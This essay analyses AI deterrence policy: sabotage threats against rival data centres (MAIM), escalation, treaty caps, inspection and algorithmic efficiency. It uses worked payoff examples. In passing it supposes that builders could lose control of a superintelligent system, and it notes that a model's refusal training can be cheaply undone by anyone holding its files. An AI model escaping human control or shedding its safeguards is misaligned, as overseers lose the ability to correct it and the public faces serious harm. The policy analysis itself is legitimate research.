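Proponents expect the threat of sabotage to restrain governments, because a project that a rival will disable before it is finished is not worth the money or the danger. Frontier training needs enormous data centres, which nobody can currently defend against the fastest missiles. A state could bury them, but construction would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Proponents think a stalemate could arise without long treaty negotiations, as soon as governments recognised that rivals could disable their projects.

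Hendrycks and colleagues still want governments to maintain the stalemate deliberately. They propose that each side state in advance how it would respond to particular actions, build its data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. A state could also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help it tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the stalemate to last years rather than decades.

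MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, since the saboteur aims to make the project fail. In the nuclear balance it is named after, each side deters an attack by being able to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Warning a rival not to begin a recursion is deterrence, but demanding that it halt models already in training is compellence.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more. This figure is the product of the probabilities of three steps, with China as the state that feels threatened. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70 percent), it must then take action that sets American development back by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). These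 probabilities are one researcher's guesses, and the result would fall to 15 percent if each were 10 points lower or rise to 39 percent if each were 10 points higher.

### Watching a rival and drawing a line

A state that threatens to sabotage dangerous projects has to know which projects are dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, think it was a push towards superintelligence, and attack. They might also miss a new method that lets China pull ahead without much new hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones.

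Spies would also have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites, and a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to understate its progress. Spying itself causes friction, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections and regular talks they recommend would improve visibility. They are right that frightened governments might act on bad intelligence even without MAIM. But a policy of sabotage gives each side another reason to hide its work, so it may reduce the visibility it depends on. A government that expects an attack may also suspect inspectors of gathering information for it, as Iran's does.

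Critics also complain that MAIM lacks a clear red line, a point at which sabotage would begin. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might finish within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months to years.

They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, but they have not said how destructive. No rival has brought down the American power grid.

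The comparison with the power grid is weak. Everyone notices a national blackout, and whoever caused it knows it took a huge risk. But AI systems already help build their successors, and their share of that work can grow gradually. Delaney points out that a government could expand its projects in steps too small to provoke anyone. Vagueness can still make a rival cautious about starting something new, but it is less useful for making the rival stop what it is already doing.

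### Whether sabotage would make a rival stop

Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that threatening to sabotage a state's AI programme gives the state little reason to halt it, because the state loses the programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply.

In the compliance condition, sabotage raises d, the chance that the target loses the programme even if it defies. If d is 0.8 and the programme is worth 120, the target can expect to keep 24 by defying and nothing by stopping. Unless failing after a long effort brings some further loss, the target would stop only if sabotage were certain to succeed. If sabotage sets the programme back but the target recovers half of what it lost, d falls to 0.4 and the target can expect to keep 72 by defying.

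Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. It might also choose slower methods over a recursion if it expected a recursion to draw the most severe response. These are reasonable arguments that MAIM would slow a rival, but they do not show that the rival would stop. If protection reduced the target's gain from defying by 30, the target would still be 72 − 30 = 42 better off defying than complying.

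Proponents also argue that a state would reveal its hostile intentions if it refused all talks and kept fortifying its data centres. But a state that only feared attack would fortify them too.

The difficulty grows if the target is the more motivated side. A state that thinks AI will decide its survival may move its projects underground or spread training over many sites, which Delaney lists as ways to continue under attack. Suppose this belief raises V from 120 to 200, and hiding the work lowers d from 0.4 to 0.2. The right side of the condition then rises from 72 to 160. The belief that makes a saboteur willing to attack also makes the target less willing to stop, and MAIM's supporters have to account for both effects.

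In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Events since then support their critics, because Iran has shut inspectors out of the bombed sites and probably still has most of its highly enriched uranium. Large data centres would be harder to hide than a few hundred kilograms of uranium, because they use so much power and give off so much heat. But a state can copy a trained model's files, so an attack might wreck the hardware and still leave the state with its best existing models.

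### Escalation

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either government could carry out a threat of sabotage on a large scale. Each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and he thinks neither could hit the other's without nuclear weapons. He also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. The threat may therefore encourage a state to hurry. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues, including Karl Mueller, fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

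Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence invites escalation anyway. A known series of steps would let each side show growing alarm without going straight to war. But many of the early steps would be covert, and Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert methods partly because training runs can also fail without sabotage, so the target may not suspect a saboteur. A target that thinks it has had an accident learns nothing about its rival's alarm. Sabotage can serve as a warning only if the target knows who did it, and finding out may cause the kind of anger that hardened American opinion in the survey experiments on provocation.

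Better computer security could also make cyberattacks and other sabotage ineffective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect AI developers to use their own systems to find and repair weaknesses in their networks. If sabotage stopped working, a state could maintain the threat only by pointing missiles at data centres, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence deserves study but may carry as much risk of nuclear war as the race it is meant to prevent.

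MAIM is therefore more convincing as an account of what frightened governments might do than as a way to persuade a determined one to stop. It could still help enforce a limit that both sides had already accepted, because each would then have less to lose by complying.

### Treaties and the case against racing

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and neither side could check that the other had stopped. They expect states to break even a signed treaty unless the threat of force deters them.

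Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, accepts the need for force, including against countries outside the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a *Time* article in which he urges governments to be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

A treaty of this kind would rely on some of the same threats as MAIM, but its members would write the rule down beforehand and send inspectors to check compliance. That should raise p, the chance of punishment for a state that cheats, and lower q, the chance of punishment for one that complies. A country that never joined would be harder to coerce, since it would face the threat without having agreed to the rule or received anything in return.

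Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement matters less because racing is against each state's own interests. They assume, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a state that pursues it invites attack from rivals who foresee that advantage. A system able to defeat any army would also endanger the state that built it if the builders lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions, and democratic government might not survive.

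They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if its rival refrains and races only if it expects the rival to race. The table gives their illustrative payoffs for one of the two states.

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If r is the chance that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 10r on average and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r). Refraining is better once r exceeds one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. This conclusion depends on how much each state values mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would refrain.

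Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing is in nobody's interest, but in one of their tables even a slight doubt about the rival gives a state reason to race. If the rival refrains, the state's payoff is 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, its payoff is 1 if it races and 0 if it refrains. They answer that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and that in 2025 neither government was investing as if it were in an all-out race.

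Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that would race despite knowing the danger. In it, American leaders believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of it. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad for them, so they build it. If inspections lowered the 20 percent to 5 percent, the same leaders would hold back.

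### Restraint and resilience

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could calm its rivals instead of threatening them, by convincing their governments that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them even if it became able to.

They see two main difficulties. A promise that binds an ordinary state may not bind one that has become much stronger than all the others, and the officials who made it will eventually change their minds or leave office. Spending money to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive state would spend it too, having even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it was still vulnerable. A public promise is credible only if voters or other countries will punish a government for breaking it, and an all-powerful state could ignore other countries.

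Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word, though the deposit might have to be enormous. They also point out that rivals will not be sure that superintelligence brings dominance, or that the United States would abuse it. Partial reassurance might therefore be enough to prevent a war.

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also proposes that the United States keep up in AI and make its data centres and society more resilient to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first and does not try to restrict the pace of AI.

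Mazarr's advice conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their data centres exposed so that the risk of attack deters racing, while Mazarr wants states to disperse, conceal and defend them to discourage attacks. His approach could reduce the fear of a sudden strike, but it would make a training cap harder to check, because inspectors would have to find and count data centres that their owners had scattered and hidden.

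Mazarr can accept continued progress because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without one country suddenly becoming dominant. James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. According to the editors' introduction, he argues that advanced AI will not allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off computer networks.

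If governments agreed with Fearon, they would fear a rival's lead less and would give up less by accepting a cap, but they might also see less need for one. Mueller adds in the same collection that a government may attack because it believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to disarm it. Sarah Kreps sees the most danger in a long period of uncertainty before such AI arrives. If she is right, a cap could prolong the danger unless it also let each side see what the other was doing.

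### A training cap in the compliance condition

A mutual cap reduces what the target loses by stopping, because it no longer has to stop alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a target would lose 120 by stopping while its rival continued. Of this, 80 comes from fear of the rival's lead, and the other 40 is what it would lose even if both stopped, such as the income from better models.

The threatened punishment, which might be tighter chip controls, sabotage or a faster American build-up, would do the target 100 units of harm. The target sees a 50 percent chance of punishment if it refuses and a 20 percent chance even if it complies. The coercer offers an inducement worth 20. For simplicity, the target is in no danger of losing its programme by force and conceding does not hurt its reputation, so d and L are zero. The left side of the condition is then (0.5 − 0.2) × 100 + 20 = 50.

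| Demand | Left side | V | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target stops | 50 | 120 | defies |
| Both stop, and the cap removes 80 percent of the fear | 50 | 56 | defies |
| Both stop, and the cap removes 90 percent of the fear | 50 | 48 | complies |
| The same 90 percent cap without any threat | 20 | 48 | defies |
| The same cap without a threat, but the target values the lower danger of losing control of AI at 28 | 20 | 20 | complies |

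The one-sided demand would fail even if punishment for refusing were certain, because the left side would rise only to 100. Persuading the target that the coercer will stop too has a much larger effect. A cap that removes 90 percent of the fear leaves 8 of the 80, so V is 40 + 8 = 48 and the target accepts. If the cap removes only 80 percent, 16 remains, V is 56, and the target refuses. The target's decision changes at 87.5 percent.

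The threat still matters because the target would lose something even under a perfectly observed cap (fourth row). It becomes unnecessary in the last row, where the target is so afraid of losing control of AI that it wants a cap for its own safety.

*Coercive Cooperation*, a newsletter essay, describes this sort of pressure, which pushes a rival towards an arrangement that would benefit both. It draws on Schelling's distinction between a threat, which commits a state to do something it would rather avoid, and a warning, which only tells the rival what the state would do anyway. Washington could warn Beijing that American developers will keep training if there is no cap. Beijing would have little reason to doubt this, so p would be close to 1. But the harm from continued American training might be much less than 100 for a target that was also racing.

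A cap would also preserve any existing gap. If 15 of the 80 came from the lead the United States already has, V would be at least 55 even if nobody cheated, and the target would refuse. The two governments could set the cap at the level of the best American models and let China catch up to it. But the United States would then have to give up its lead, and the American government has to find the cap acceptable too.

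### What inspectors would have to detect

How much a cap reduces the target's fear depends on how likely the target thinks its rival is to pull ahead in secret. In the example, the target can accept at most a 12.5 percent chance. That chance depends on whether the rival will try to cheat and whether inspectors will catch it in time.

| Chance that the rival tries to cheat | Share of attempts that inspectors must catch in time |
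|---|---|
| 100% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 50% |

Good inspections both detect cheating and deter it, because a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to try. But detection has to come early, because proof that a rival finished a forbidden model six months ago is no use to a state that can no longer catch up. The risk of a secret breakout also accumulates over time. If it were 3 percent a year, it would exceed 14 percent over five years, and the target would refuse a cap of that length.

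Inspectors also have to avoid false alarms, which raise q because they could lead to the punishment of a state that had complied. Once q passes 22 percent, the target refuses even a cap that removes 90 percent of its fear.

How close current methods come to this standard depends on what the cap limits. Patell and Guest say a rival would need to check two claims: that the AI systems a country has declared lack the dangerous capability, and that the country has no undeclared systems. They describe the technology for checking the first claim as relatively new. Developers also want to keep their methods secret, and anyone who has a model's files can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. To check the second claim, inspectors might have to track large numbers of chips throughout the country.

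A limit on computing power avoids some of these difficulties, because inspectors can count chips without judging what a model can do. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would need new data centres so large that other countries could easily see them being built. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

Satellites are less useful for checking how a country uses the data centres it already has. Each side would still be running its existing models on huge numbers of chips, and inspectors would need to know whether some had been switched to training. Special hardware might report this or enforce a limit, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and report only whether it complied.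 They call this speculative, though Hendrycks and Khoja see early promise in more recent work on verification.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same theory of arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that limits work best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" where neither condition holds, so inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman apply an earlier version of the theory to superintelligence alone and are hopeful about limiting it, because they expect such a project to be separate from ordinary AI. A training cap falls nearer the dead zone, because companies train frontier models to sell to customers and inspectors could not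 treat a large training run as a separate military project.

Current methods could therefore probably detect a huge new data centre, but there is much less reason to think they could catch three-quarters of attempts to misuse existing ones. None of these researchers gives a measured detection rate.

### How better algorithms loosen a cap

A fixed limit on computing power would also become less effective over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers can improve algorithms and chips without large data centres, so they expect deterrence to slow AI only temporarily. DeepSeek's R1 was an early sign of how much computing power developers could save.

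Suppose that every year developers halve the computation needed for a given level of capability, while the cap stays at 100 units. After three years, a legal run of 100 units achieves what would have taken 800 units at the start, and a secret run needs only 12.5 units to match the best model the cap originally allowed. Inspectors would have to look for projects an eighth of the original size, which a cheat could divide among several ordinary sites.

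The worked example has little margin for this. If the cap removes 90 percent of the target's fear in the first year and 2 percentage points less each year after that, V rises from 48 to 49.6 in the second year and 51.2 in the third. The target accepts the cap for two years and then wants to leave.

The two sides could lower the permitted amount of computation each year, but they would then have to inspect more and more small projects, many of them harmless. A limit on capability would not need such revisions, but it would rely on the tests that researchers find hardest. A cap that lasted a few years, with a date for revising it, would be easier to keep than a permanent one, and might still be worth having if researchers used the time to improve inspections and learn how to control more capable systems.

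### Which assurances a target would need

Above all, the target would need to know that the coercer was stopping too. American data centres would have to open to inspectors at the same time and on the same terms as Chinese ones. If one side had to stop first, it would face the one-sided demand, with a V of 120, until the other followed.

The target would also want punishment to depend only on training. American chip controls now apply regardless of what China does about training, so Washington would have to say which ones it would lift, and when. It would also have to keep disputes over Taiwan or trade from delaying that relief.

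Both sides would need a promise that inspectors would not steal methods or choose targets for an attack. The location of a large data centre is rarely secret, so inspections would reveal less about where to strike than they would in Iran, but they could reveal much more about how a company builds its models. An AI inspector that gave a simple verdict might protect those secrets, but only if both governments trusted its software.

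The target would have to consider what might happen when the cap ended. While both sides kept the cap, they would avoid Patell and Guest's hardest case, in which the United States has gained overwhelming power and must promise not to use it. But one side could prepare quietly and resume training before the other was ready. A long notice period would reduce this danger. The two governments could also adapt Patell and Guest's idea of a deposit, in which each would place assets with a third party and lose them if it left early. The deposit would only have to exceed what a state could gain from a head start, which is much less than what it might gain from dominating the world.

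None of this would stop a new American president from abandoning the agreement, as Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. A target would therefore probably insist on keeping its chips and researchers, as Iran kept most of its centrifuges in 2015, so that it could resume training if the other side did.
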